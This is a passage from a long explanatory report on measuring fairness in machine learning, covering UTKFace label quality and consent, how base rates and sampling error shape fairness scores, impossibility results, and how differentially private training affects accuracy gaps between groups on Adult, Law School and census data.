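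Klein and Nabi's method splits what a model learns about a face into two parts, one for the task and one that absorbs the sensitive information, and then discards the second. They compare it with six other methods, whose scores they take from an earlier paper. Their method has the highest accuracy (85%) and the lowest equalized odds difference (0.05), but its demographic parity difference is 0.16. FADES, the method from that earlier paper, has an accuracy of 80%, an equalized odds difference of 0.06 and a demographic parity difference of 0.10, so which of the two is fairer depends on the measure. The seven methods' accuracies range from 72% to 85%, but without the share of faces over 35, a reader cannot tell how far any of them is above a constant predictor.

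Demographic parity is also an odd goal for Yang and colleagues' task, because a prediction of "woman" is neither a benefit nor a burden. A gap in error rates is easier to interpret, because it means the classifier gets people's gender wrong more often for some groups than for others.

### Scoring more than two groups

The fairness measures in the earlier sections subtract one group's rate from another's. With five groups there are ten possible pairs, so researchers usually report the range, which is the highest rate minus the lowest:

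Equal opportunity difference = max(TPR of each group) − min(TPR of each group)

TPR is the true positive rate. Yang and colleagues score demographic parity and accuracy the same way. Tran, Fioretto and colleagues (2023), in *FairDP*, define unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups, which always gives the same number as Yang and colleagues' method. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, apply the same idea to the accuracy each group loses through private training.

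In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) trained a gender classifier on UTKFace and reported how often it recognized women as women and men as men. The third column below is 100% minus their figure for men, and the last column adds the two rates.

| Group | Women recognized as women | Men taken for women | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
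| White | 83.0% | 19.9% | 102.9 |
| Black | 55.0% | 7.5% | 62.5 |
| East Asian | 88.2% | 29.9% | 118.1 |
| Southeast Asian | 86.5% | 35.0% | 121.5 |
| Indian | 76.0% | 11.0% | 87.0 |

The classifier mistook 45% of Black women for men but correctly classified 92.5% of Black men, so an average over both sexes would hide much of the problem. These figures may not describe UTKFace accurately, though. The dataset has a single code for Asian people, so the split into East and Southeast Asian must rely on labels from elsewhere. Bahiru and colleagues also report that UTKFace lacks people aged 0 to 2 and over 70, which contradicts AICIP's age range.

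The same table gives several fairness scores, depending on which gender counts as positive and how a paper defines equalized odds:

| Measure | Score in points |
|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference, "woman" as positive | 33.2 |
| Equal opportunity difference, "man" as positive | 27.5 |
| Equalized odds difference, larger of the two ranges | 33.2 |
| Equalized odds difference, the two ranges added | 60.7 |
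| Equalized odds difference, range of the sums | 59.0 |

Yang and colleagues use the last definition. They add each group's true positive rate to its false positive rate and take the range of the sums. Here the result is close to the sum of the two separate ranges, because groups with high true positive rates also tend to have high false positive rates. The definition fails when the two rates differ between groups in opposite directions. For example, if a classifier recognizes 90% of the women in one group and mistakes 10% of the men for women, while in another group the rates are 70% and 30%, it is worse for the second group. But both sums are 100, so the score is zero. The other two definitions give 20 and 40 points.

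A range also depends only on the best and worst groups. If the classifier recognized 83% of Indian women instead of 76%, the equal opportunity difference would still be 33.2 points, but it would fall to 12.2 points if the classifier recognized 76% of Black women.

Chance also tends to produce a larger gap between the best and worst groups when there are more groups. If a classifier treated every group identically and all the groups were the same size, the expected gap would be about twice as large for five groups as for two. A score for five ethnic groups is therefore not comparable with a score for two genders. Scores can vary widely between runs as well. Yang and colleagues' ordinary classifier, trained without privacy protection, had an equal opportunity difference of 8.3 points, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points over five runs.

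Tran and colleagues also suggest combining attributes, so that Black women and Black men become separate groups. On UTKFace, combining two genders with five ethnicities gives ten groups. This would suit a task such as age estimation, but it creates more small groups.

### How many labels are wrong?

Danışman checked the gender labels in UTKFace and several other face datasets by hand. UTKFace had 11,523 images labeled as women and 12,581 as men before the corrections, and 11,572 and 12,531 after them, with one image fewer in total. At least 49 images, about 0.2% of the dataset, must have been relabeled from men to women. The true number of errors could be much higher, because corrections in opposite directions cancel out in these totals. *Towards Reducing Bias in Gender Classification* also mentions correcting "a few wrongly labelled images".

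An error rate of 0.2% would be low. Across well-known datasets, *labeling errors everywhere* reports rates from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.1% in QuickDraw (sketches). It summarizes *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, which found that correcting the errors in two image benchmarks did not change how models ranked, but that larger models reproduced systematic labeling errors more than smaller ones did. This effect grew with the share of wrong labels. UTKFace's errors may well be systematic, because its labels began as one program's estimates.

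A few label errors can distort a fairness score if they fall mostly in one group. Suppose all 49 of those women were in the "Others" group. If that group's gender balance matched the whole dataset's, about 880 of its members would be labeled as men. A classifier that got every face right would then appear to misclassify 5.6% of the men in that group as women, and none in the other groups. If the errors were spread evenly, the rate would be 0.4% in every group.

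There is some reason to expect label errors to be more common for some groups than others. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021), which examined other face datasets, found wrong identity labels almost exclusively among people with non-Western names. In *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025), a single annotator spent 200 hours labeling images, and the paper acknowledges that living in Europe may have made the annotator more likely to mislabel Asian faces. Two people then reviewed every case where the annotator and the paper's automatic method disagreed. AICIP does not say who checked UTKFace's labels.

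### Labels by appearance

Danışman's check covers only gender, the easiest of the three labels. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), three workers labeled each person in a set of images. All three agreed on gender in 92.5% of cases but on age group in only 48.8%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for age, and agreement on ethnicity was also moderate.

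*SynPAIN* (2025) found much better agreement. Its two annotators matched the intended gender and age every time, and the intended race or ethnicity 93.0% and 90.5% of the time. But those faces were synthetic, generated to look like members of a chosen group, so they were probably easier to label than photographs from the web. UTKFace also gives age in years, which is much harder to guess than a broad age group.

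A dataset can record such disagreement. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for fairness in computer vision, trained its annotators until they reached a set accuracy and published all three skin tone ratings for each person. UTKFace gives a single set of labels per face, so users can't tell the clear cases from the doubtful ones.

*One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) trained a classifier on each of four other face datasets to label faces as Black, white, Asian or Indian. The classifiers performed similarly on one another's data, which suggests that appearance labels are not arbitrary and that the datasets share core rules for assigning race. Labels that follow these rules can still differ from how people describe themselves.

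Whether labels should record how people look or how they identify depends on the research question. People often discriminate based on how someone looks to them, so labels based on appearance are reasonable for studying that discrimination. A researcher checking whether a gender classifier is right about people needs to know how those people identify. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) describes datasets of both kinds. People in CCD stated their own gender, while crowdworkers for MIAP rated how masculine or feminine each person looked and could answer "Unknown". UTKFace's gender labels allow only male or female.

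The "Others" group has the same problem as "non-white" in the Law School data, because it combines Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people, among others. Some papers, such as *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, drop the group. *Towards Reducing Bias in Gender Classification* kept it and tested on 474 faces from each group. This balances the test set but removes 28% of the "Others" faces from training, compared with only 5% of the white faces.

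### Age and image quality as hidden causes

A gap between ethnic groups need not come from ethnicity. If one group's photographs show older people or are blurrier, a classifier may do worse on that group for those reasons alone. In Bahiru and colleagues' results for UTKFace, the classifier recognized 89.1% of women in their twenties and 68.0% of women in their sixties. Suppose that in one ethnic group 80% of the women are in their twenties and the rest are in their sixties, and that the other group has the opposite mix:

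0.8 × 89.1% + 0.2 × 68.0% = 84.9%

0.2 × 89.1% + 0.8 × 68.0% = 72.2%

The classifier would have an equal opportunity difference of 12.7 points between the groups without treating anyone differently by ethnicity. A researcher can test for this by comparing people of similar ages, since every file name includes an age.

Image quality is harder to check because it has no label. AICIP notes large variation in pose, lighting, resolution and how much of the face is visible, but gives no breakdown by group. Only 8,109 of the 11,572 images of women remained after Danışman's preprocessing, which relied on automatic face and eye detection. The software presumably failed on most of the others, and a study that uses such a filter measures fairness only on faces that are easier to detect.

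### Consent, and what could replace UTKFace

AICIP describes no attempt to ask the people in the photographs for permission, and some of them are babies, who could not have consented. It allows only non-commercial research, notes that the copyright belongs to the original owners, and offers to remove an image if its owner asks. But people would first have to discover that their picture is in the dataset, and the owner of a photograph is often not the person in it. Removing an image from AICIP's copy would not remove it from the version on Kaggle. Differential privacy limits what a trained model reveals, but anyone can still download the photographs.

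Other face datasets have been taken down over similar concerns. LaChance and Fabris report that IBM's Diversity in Faces went offline after a class-action lawsuit and that Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M is no longer on its website, although researchers still use withdrawn datasets and others derived from them.

Several newer collections fix part of the problem. Bahiru and colleagues built BalancedFace by combining UTKFace, FairFace and other public images into a more even mix of ages, races and genders. Training on it cut the gap between the best- and worst-recognized groups of women from 33.2 to 8.9 points, with a slight drop in overall accuracy. But BalancedFace reuses the same web photographs, so it doesn't address consent. *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set* (2023) presents its collection as legally and ethically compliant, but its images were also gathered by crawling, and legal compliance doesn't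 mean the people pictured were asked. The dataset labels age only as young or old, so it cannot support the over-35 task.

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE, 2025) contains 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and territories. The participants agreed to take part, were paid and can withdraw their images. They also reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so researchers can test a classifier against what people say about themselves instead of an annotator's impression.

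FHIBE can replace UTKFace for checking whether a finished model works equally well for different groups of adults, but not for research on children's faces. It is also poorly suited to training, because Sony intends it mainly for testing models for bias and it has less than half as many images as UTKFace, with about five per person. Private learning needs data from many people, because the noise that hides one person's contribution harms the model less when thousands of others contribute.

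## How do group sizes and base rates change a fairness score?

A classifier that made no mistakes would have a demographic parity difference between men and women of about 20 points on Adult and 3.4 points on Credit Default, because the gap between men's and women's base rates is larger in Adult. Anyone who compares a fairness score with zero, or with a score from another dataset, needs to know how much of it comes from the data.

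### The gap that a perfect classifier leaves

As with the twenty people in the first example, a perfect classifier's demographic parity difference equals the gap in base rates. These are the gaps for the four tabular datasets, worked out from the group shares that Le Quy and colleagues list:

| Dataset | Groups | Base rates | Perfect classifier's demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men, women | 31.3%, 11.4% | 19.9 points |
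| Law School | White, non-white | 92.1%, 72.3% | 19.8 points |
| Bank Marketing | Unmarried, married | 14.1%, 10.1% | 4.0 points |
| Credit Default | Men, women | 24.2%, 20.8% | 3.4 points |

Although the survey's Bayesian network had no link between marital status and subscription, unmarried clients subscribed 1.4 times as often as married ones.

Real classifiers make mistakes, and these also affect the gap. In a group with base rate b, the share of people who receive the positive prediction is

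b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose both rates are the same in the two groups, so the classifier satisfies equalized odds. Subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

demographic parity difference = (b₁ − b₂) × (TPR − FPR)

The last factor is 0 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. A classifier with equal error rates in both groups therefore looks less fair by demographic parity as it becomes more accurate. It can satisfy both criteria only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are no better than guessing.

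The formula helps explain the scores of the logistic regressions that Le Quy and colleagues trained on each dataset. On Adult, the model had a demographic parity difference of 5.6 points. With the same average error rates for men and women, the formula gives 5.0 points, so nearly all of the difference comes from the base rates. On Law School, the same calculation gives 5.1 points, but the model's actual difference was 19.4. The rest comes from the model's different error rates for white and non-white students. Among students who went on to fail the bar exam, it predicted a pass for 89% of the white students and 47% of the non-white students. Among those who passed, it predicted failure for fewer than 1% of the white students and 9% of the non-white students.

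### Criteria that cannot all hold

Unequal base rates also create a conflict between equalized odds and equal precision, where precision is the share of positive predictions that are right. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 women with a base rate of 10% and 1,000 men with a base rate of 30%. A classifier finds 60% of the positives in each group, and 75% of its positive predictions are right in each group. Its false positive rate is then 2.2% for women (20 of 900) and 8.6% for men (60 of 700), which violates equalized odds.

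| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 100 | 300 |
| Positives that the classifier finds | 60 | 180 |
| All positive predictions | 80 | 240 |
| Wrong positive predictions | 20 | 60 |
| Truly negative | 900 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 8.6% |

The classifier is nearly four times as likely to wrongly predict a positive outcome for a truly negative man as for a truly negative woman. A researcher could lower the men's false positive rate to 2.2% and still correctly identify 180 truly positive men. Only about 16 men would then be false positives, so precision would be 92% for men and 75% for women.

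Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general rule:

FPR = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates are proportional to b / (1 − b), where b is a group's base rate, the share of its members whose true label is positive.

The rule explains a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scored Florida defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which sold the tool, answered that its high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups. Both claims were true of the data, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, if precision and true positive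 rates were equal across the groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

The same two conditions would make the false positive rate 3.5 times as high for men as for women on Adult, and 4.5 times as high for white students as for others on Law School. The ratios would be much smaller on Bank Marketing (about 1.5) and Credit Default (1.2).

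The logistic regression that Le Quy and colleagues trained on Adult came close to satisfying equalized odds, with gaps between men and women of 1.9 points in the true positive rate and 1 point in the false positive rate. Its precision therefore had to differ. The published rates imply that 70% of the men it predicted to earn above $50,000 actually did, compared with 46% of the women.

Classifiers that output probabilities face a similar limit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

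- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who get a score of 30%, 30% are truly positive, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: truly positive people have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: truly negative people have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that all three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. The argument is short. Let y be the average score of a group's positives and x the average score of its negatives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so

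b × y + (1 − b) × x = b

which rearranges to

x = b / (1 − b) × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If b differs between the groups, this is possible only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

If men and women above the decision threshold both have an average score of 60%, a calibrated model with Adult's base rates must give men below the threshold an average score of 18% and women below it an average of 5%. With Credit Default's base rates by sex, those averages are 13% for men and 11% for women.

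Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can all hold approximately only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. Adult and Law School therefore test how a method handles the conflict between the conditions, while Bank Marketing and Credit Default barely test this. Scoring well on several criteria at once is not necessarily difficult on Credit Default.

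### What a constant predictor already gets right

Base rates also set the floor for accuracy. The table's last column is the share of the constant predictor's errors that the logistic regression avoided.

| Dataset | Constant predictor's accuracy | Logistic regression's accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 75.2% | 78.6% | 62.5% | 14% |
| Bank Marketing | 88.3% | 88.6% | 57.2% | 2% |
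| Credit Default | 77.9% | 78.2% | 50.0% | None |
| Law School | 89.0% | 90.7% | 62.6% | 16% |

An accuracy of 88% would be much better than a constant predictor's on Adult but slightly worse on Bank Marketing. Small improvements can also be due to chance. On Credit Default, the model was itself a constant predictor and appears to gain 0.3 points only because its test data happened to contain slightly fewer defaulters than the full file.

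The gain on Bank Marketing is about the same size, though that model did learn something. In a test set of about 13,560 clients, it correctly identified about 260 subscribers and wrongly flagged about 225 other clients, so it made about 35 more correct predictions than a constant predictor. Accuracy barely reflects the 260 subscribers the model identified, but balanced accuracy shows that it is not constant.

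Accuracy is a more useful measure for predicting gender on UTKFace, where a constant predictor is right only about 52% of the time.

Comparing accuracy between groups is also misleading on Adult, where even a constant predictor is more accurate for women than for men. The logistic regression classified 88.0% of women correctly, slightly less than the constant predictor's 88.6%.

Some formulas also let group size affect the score directly. Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021) list 16 fairness measures, including an "error difference" that divides each group's errors by the number of people in both groups together. On Law School, the logistic regression was wrong about 20% of non-white students and 7% of white students, a gap of 12 points. Their formula gives 3% for non-white students and 6% for white students, because there are five times as many white students. The score is therefore 3 points,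 and the white students appear worse off.

### How much of a gap is chance?

A test set is a sample of people, and another sample would give a somewhat different gap. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For a gap between two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people, it is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

If the true rates are equal, chance produces a gap of more than two standard errors only about one time in twenty.

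On Adult, the logistic regression's true positive rate was 31.9% for women and 30.1% for men. The test set had about 13,570 people, of whom about 500 were women above the line and 2,860 were men above it. The standard error is therefore

√( 0.319 × 0.681/500 + 0.301 × 0.699/2,860 ) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points. The measured gap of 1.9 points is smaller than that, so the result does not show which sex the model served better. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of women above the line.

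The table gives the gaps on three datasets, each followed by its standard error. The last column is the gap in the true negative rate, the share of real negatives that the model correctly classifies. This gap is the same size as the gap in the false positive rate.

| Dataset | Demographic parity | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 5.6 ± 0.5 | 1.9 ± 2.3 | 1.0 ± 0.5 |
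| Bank Marketing, by marital status | 1.5 ± 0.3 | 2.0 ± 1.9 | 0.6 ± 0.2 |
| Law School, by race | 19.4 ± 1.3 | 8.6 ± 1.1 | 41.9 ± 3.4 |

The demographic parity figure for Bank Marketing is consistent with the other published rates only if the labels of the two marital groups are swapped somewhere in the results. A swap would barely change the standard errors.

On Law School, the model correctly identified 11% of the white students who failed and 53% of the non-white students who failed. These rates come from only about 410 white and 275 non-white students, but the gap is twelve times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance.

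Chance also biases these scores upward, because papers usually report the size of a gap and ignore its direction. A classifier with equal true positive rates for men and women would still show an average gap of about 1.8 points on Adult's test set, almost exactly what the logistic regression scored. This bias is larger for smaller groups, so a method can look less fair because researchers tested it on fewer people.

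Gaps between Bank Marketing's age groups are harder to measure. At the average subscription rate, a 30% test set would contain only about 70 subscribers who are under 25 or over 60. If a classifier found half of the subscribers in each age group, the measured gap between the groups would have a standard error of about 6 points, so a gap of 10 points could be due to chance. If the small group subscribed at twice the average rate, the standard error would still be more than 4 points.

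Cross-validation makes better use of the data by splitting the file into parts and testing on each in turn. Even if every client is tested once, the standard error is still about 3.3 points. Detecting a 5-point gap with a single 30% test set would take a file with about 15,000 clients in the smaller group.

### When one outcome is rare

Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, studied six fairness measures without using any particular dataset or model. They listed every way of dividing 56 imaginary people by group, true outcome and prediction, which gave 553,270,671 tables. They then calculated the measures for each table and compared the results across different shares of positives and group sizes.

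When positives are rare, the equal opportunity gap can take only a few values, while demographic parity and the accuracy gap can still take many. With only two positives, one in each group, each group's true positive rate is either 0 or 1, so the difference is zero in half of the possible cases and 100 percentage points in the other half. The false positive rate gap has the same problem when negatives are rare. The precision gap was the least stable in later tests.

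This suggests that equal opportunity is the more fragile measure on Adult, Bank Marketing and Credit Default, where positives are rare. On Law School, where few students fail, the false positive rate gap is more fragile. The standard errors above are consistent with this. On Law School, they are 1.1 points for the true positive rate and 3.4 for the true negative rate.

Brzezinski and colleagues also found that the relative size of the groups mattered little, except when a measure was undefined because a group had no positives. This finding is weak evidence about real test sets, because they treated all the tables as equally likely. A group's true positive rate was therefore as likely to be near 10% as near 90%, however many positives the group had, and a large group did not give a more reliable estimate than a small one. They acknowledge that equal likelihood is a strong assumption and that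 using only 56 people exaggerates how often scores are undefined or exactly zero.

They then trained six kinds of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from Adult, varying the share with high incomes from 1% to 99%. Demographic parity stayed fairly stable, while equal opportunity became erratic when few people had high incomes. At 1%, a test set contained only about four people with high incomes.

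But in each sample, women made up the same share of high earners as of low earners, so men and women had equal base rates. This design isolates the effect of rare outcomes but removes the gap in base rates that drives demographic parity in the real data. When Ding and colleagues changed that gap by moving Adult's income threshold, demographic parity changed substantially.

### Would another training run give the same score?

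The standard errors above treat the trained model as fixed. A second training run can produce a different model, especially on a different sample of the training data. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured this by training 101 models on random resamples of the same data and checking how often two of them agreed about a person. If 51 models predict a high income for someone and 50 do not, two models picked at random agree only about half the time, so the prediction depends on which model the researcher trained.

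On Adult, random forests, which combine many decision trees, gave the same prediction more than 90% of the time for most people, though less often for men than for women. Cooper and colleagues then built combined models that made no prediction when the individual models' predictions differed too much. One version made no prediction for 28% of men and 11% of women.

The paper's main conclusion was that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair once researchers average over many models, with Adult as one of two exceptions. But its tables don't use the usual error rates. For women in Adult, the logistic regression has a false positive rate of 2.3% and a false negative rate of 5.5%, which add up to the total error rate of 7.8%. That can happen only if both figures are shares of all women. A false negative rate is normally a share of only the women who earn more than $50,000.

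The usual rates can be calculated from the same tables. The models predicted a high income for 8.2% of women, correctly for 5.9% and wrongly for 2.3%. They missed another 5.5% of women who did have high incomes, so they found 52% of high-earning women (5.9 / 11.4). The same calculation for men gives 62%. The published figures show the models missing men more often, by 6.7 points, because they count misses as a share of everyone in the group. Among high earners alone, the models missed women more often, by about 10 points.

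The correction also weakens the broader conclusion. On COMPAS, the version that declines to predict in doubtful cases has published gaps of 3 points in false positives and 4 in false negatives, but the usual calculation gives about 9 and 21 points. Credit Default, however, looks close to fair after the correction. Logistic regression identified about 23% of the women who defaulted and 24% of the men who did, and random forests identified 37% and 38%. Both caught some defaulters, unlike the model that predicted no defaults.

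The corrected result for Adult also conflicts with the one from Le Quy and colleagues, whose logistic regression found a slightly larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. The two results differ by more than 11 points, about five times the standard error of the smaller gap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The models of Cooper and colleagues were about 85% accurate, compared with 78.6% for the logistic regression, and found far more high earners. The near-zero gap in the logistic regression probably reflects a weak model more than a feature of Adult.

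*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) tried to estimate how many training runs a fairness comparison needs. It trained one speech recognition setup six times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made in training. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, two single runs have to differ by more than 2.77σ for the difference to stand out from that variation. The factor is 1.96 × √2, because both runs vary. For one comparison between accents, detecting a moderate difference would have taken 94 runs of each system. Six runs give only a rough estimate of σ.

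The same reasoning applies to the UTKFace classifier that Yang and colleagues trained five times. Its equal opportunity difference had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across those runs. If a rival method varied as much, scores from single runs of the two would have to differ by more than 15 points to suggest a real difference between the methods. Reliably detecting a true difference of 5 points would take about 20 runs of each.

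Some models vary less. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of fairness corrections for early warning systems, repeated its procedure with 20 seeds and got almost identical results. It used logistic regression, which has a single best solution that training reaches from almost any starting point. The true positive rate for one group, 42 people of unknown gender, was 66.7% in every run. But the published rates imply that only 18 of the 42 were truly positive, so this rate has a standard error of 11 points. Repeating the training does not reduce that error, because all 20 runs used the same 18 people.

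## Does private training widen the gaps between groups on these data?

Private training sometimes widens the gaps, depending on which groups and which gap a researcher measures. On Adult, DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for men than for women, although men outnumber women two to one. On newer census data with a group that makes up only 2% of the rows, DP-SGD leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged but widens the gap in error rates by about six points. Some researchers report that privacy makes classifiers fairer, which can happen because a model that learns less makes more similar predictions for everyone.

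### One step of DP-SGD

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that turn a person's features into a prediction, in many small steps. In DP-SGD, each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of records.
2. For each record, compute the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how strongly, and in which direction, that record pushes each weight.
3. Measure the gradient's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If it is above a fixed limit C, shrink the whole gradient until its length is C. This is called clipping.
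4. Add up the gradients, then add random noise to each number in the total. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ × C.
5. Divide by the batch size and move the weights by a small fraction of the result.

Private training adds clipping and noise to ordinary training. Clipping limits how much one person can add to the summed gradient, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. A calculation tracks the privacy lost over all the training steps and gives the final ε.

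Private training clips each record's gradient to a maximum length, which can push the model the wrong way for a small group. A batch of 256 records from Adult contains about 85 women, 9 of whom earn more than $50,000. Suppose the model gives each woman a 9% chance of earning that much, and a single weight controls this estimate. In logistic regression, a gradient is proportional to the model's error, which is 0.91 for each of the 9 women and 0.09 for each of the other 76. Say their gradients have lengths of 4 and 0.4. Without clipping, the 9 women's gradients add up to 36 and the others' add up to about 30 in the opposite direction, so the estimate rises toward the batch's actual share of 11%. Clipping gradients to a length of 1 reduces the first total to 9 and leaves the second unchanged, so the estimate falls.

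| | Push up from 9 women above the line | Push down from 76 women below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 36 | 30.4 | 5.6 up |
| Clipping at C = 1 | 9 | 30.4 | 21.4 down |

Without clipping, the weight rises, as it should, because 11% of the women are above the income threshold. With clipping, it falls until the model's predicted probability that these women are above the threshold is only about 3%. Nothing in the procedure refers to sex. High-earning women are disadvantaged because they are few and the model is badly wrong about them, which makes their gradients long enough to be clipped.

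Noise also affects small groups more. With σ = 1 and C = 1, it typically changes each total by about 1, however many people contributed. The 52 high-earning men in the same batch can contribute up to 52, so the noise is about 2% of their largest possible contribution. It is 11% for the 9 women and 100% for a group with one member in the batch.

### From face photographs to census records

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, first reported that neural networks trained with DP-SGD lose much more accuracy on underrepresented groups than on others. Their gender classifier was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was larger than in the model trained without privacy. They found the same pattern in other tasks, including sentiment analysis of text, and attributed it to both clipping and noise.

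*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) describes how later researchers revised parts of this account. Farrand and colleagues (2020) found unequal losses even with slightly unbalanced groups and weak privacy. They also found that very strong privacy could narrow gaps, because the model became more random. Xu and colleagues (2021) showed that group size is not the only cause, since a majority group can lose more than a minority if its gradients are longer.

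De Oliveira and colleagues (2023) reached the most optimistic conclusion, that private training need not widen the gaps if researchers choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, specifically for it. Researchers had usually chosen them for ordinary training and reused them for private training.

### Does retuning remove the effect?

Demelius and colleagues tested this claim on six datasets, including Adult and Law School. For the tabular data they used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, and trained the private models at ε = 5. They tried 128 combinations of hyperparameters without privacy and 384 with it. They then compared a non-private model, a private model that reused its hyperparameters, and a private model with hyperparameters chosen for private training. For the model that reused hyperparameters, they still chose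 the best clipping limit.

The table shows three of the datasets. The employment data come from the newer census survey that Ding and colleagues proposed as a replacement for Adult, and the groups are people with and without difficulty seeing. All gaps are in percentage points, and equalized odds means the larger of the two gaps in error rates.

| Data and groups | Measure | No privacy | Private, reused settings | Private, retuned |
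|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | Accuracy | 85.6% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| | Accuracy gap | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| | Demographic parity difference | 17.1 | 18.3 | 16.8 |
| | Equalized odds difference | 6.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Law School, by sex | Accuracy | 85.8% | 82.4% | 83.0% |
| | Accuracy gap | 2.0 | 2.2 | – |
| | Demographic parity difference | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| | Equalized odds difference | 4.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
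| Employment, by difficulty seeing | Accuracy | 83.3% | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| | Accuracy gap | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| | Demographic parity difference | 38.5 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| | Equalized odds difference | 41.8 | 47.7 | 47.6 |

The missing figure for Law School is almost certainly misprinted in the paper, which reports a gap of 9.2 points but describes it as a significant improvement on 2.2.

On Adult, retuning removed the rise in demographic parity and equalized odds differences but only part of the rise in the accuracy gap. On the employment data, it removed none of the increase in gaps. People with difficulty seeing make up about 2% of those rows, and the gap in error rates between them and everyone else grew by about six points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only the average effect of privacy would have missed the wider gap.

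On Law School, private training seems to have made the model fairer by equalized odds but much worse overall. About 80% of students in this version pass. The ordinary model beat a constant predictor by about 6 points and the retuned private model by only about 3, and nearly constant models tend to look fair. Men and women also have the same pass rate in these data, so private training had little difference to amplify. Comparing white and Black students would have been a harder test.

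Whether the gap widens also depends on the measure. On Adult, the gap between men and women in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people, was 4.8 points without privacy and 4.7 with it. De Oliveira and colleagues used AUC, whereas most earlier researchers used accuracy, and this may explain part of the disagreement. One private model on Adult, with a badly chosen clipping limit, had an AUC of 0.81 but gave nobody a positive prediction, so its demographic parity and equalized odds differences were both zero.

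Demelius and colleagues compared the private and ordinary models in 83 ways without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so a few of the differences they count as significant are probably due to chance. The stated ε of 5 also covers only a single training run. Choosing the best of 384 settings uses the private data again, so the true guarantee for the retuned model is weaker. Demelius and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research suggesting that the extra leakage is small in practice.

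They also tested DPSGD-Global-Adapt, a variant by Esipova and colleagues (2022), who attributed the unequal losses to clipping that changes the direction of a step. The variant shrinks all the gradients by the same factor instead of shrinking only the long ones. In the example of the 85 women, it would cut every gradient to a quarter, giving 9 up and 7.6 down. The total, 1.4 up, is in the right direction but is now barely larger than the noise. In the experiments, the tuned variant matched the ordinary model's accuracy on Adult (85.6%) but did no better than DP-SGD on Law School.

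### Why men lose more accuracy on Adult

A wider accuracy gap sounds like bad news for the smaller group, but on Adult classifiers are more accurate for women. If that holds for the models of Demelius and colleagues, whose data are 32% women, their published figures imply the following accuracies:

| | No privacy | Private, reused settings | Private, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 82.0% | 81.1% | 81.5% |
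| Women | 93.2% | 93.0% | 93.3% |

Private training lowered accuracy for men by almost a percentage point with the reused settings and by about half a point after retuning. Accuracy for women fell by almost nothing, but it barely reflects how many high-earning women a model correctly identifies.

Differences in base rates may explain why private training lowers accuracy more for men than for women on Adult. A model that learns less predicts the most common label, "below $50,000", for more people. That label is wrong for about three in ten men and one in nine women. If this explanation is right, moving the income threshold should change which sex loses more accuracy.

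Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*, ran an experiment that fits this prediction. They did not use DP-SGD. Instead, they altered the training records themselves, as if each person had added noise before handing over their data. This is called local differential privacy, and the method they used is randomized response. A person reports the true value of an attribute with probability

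e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

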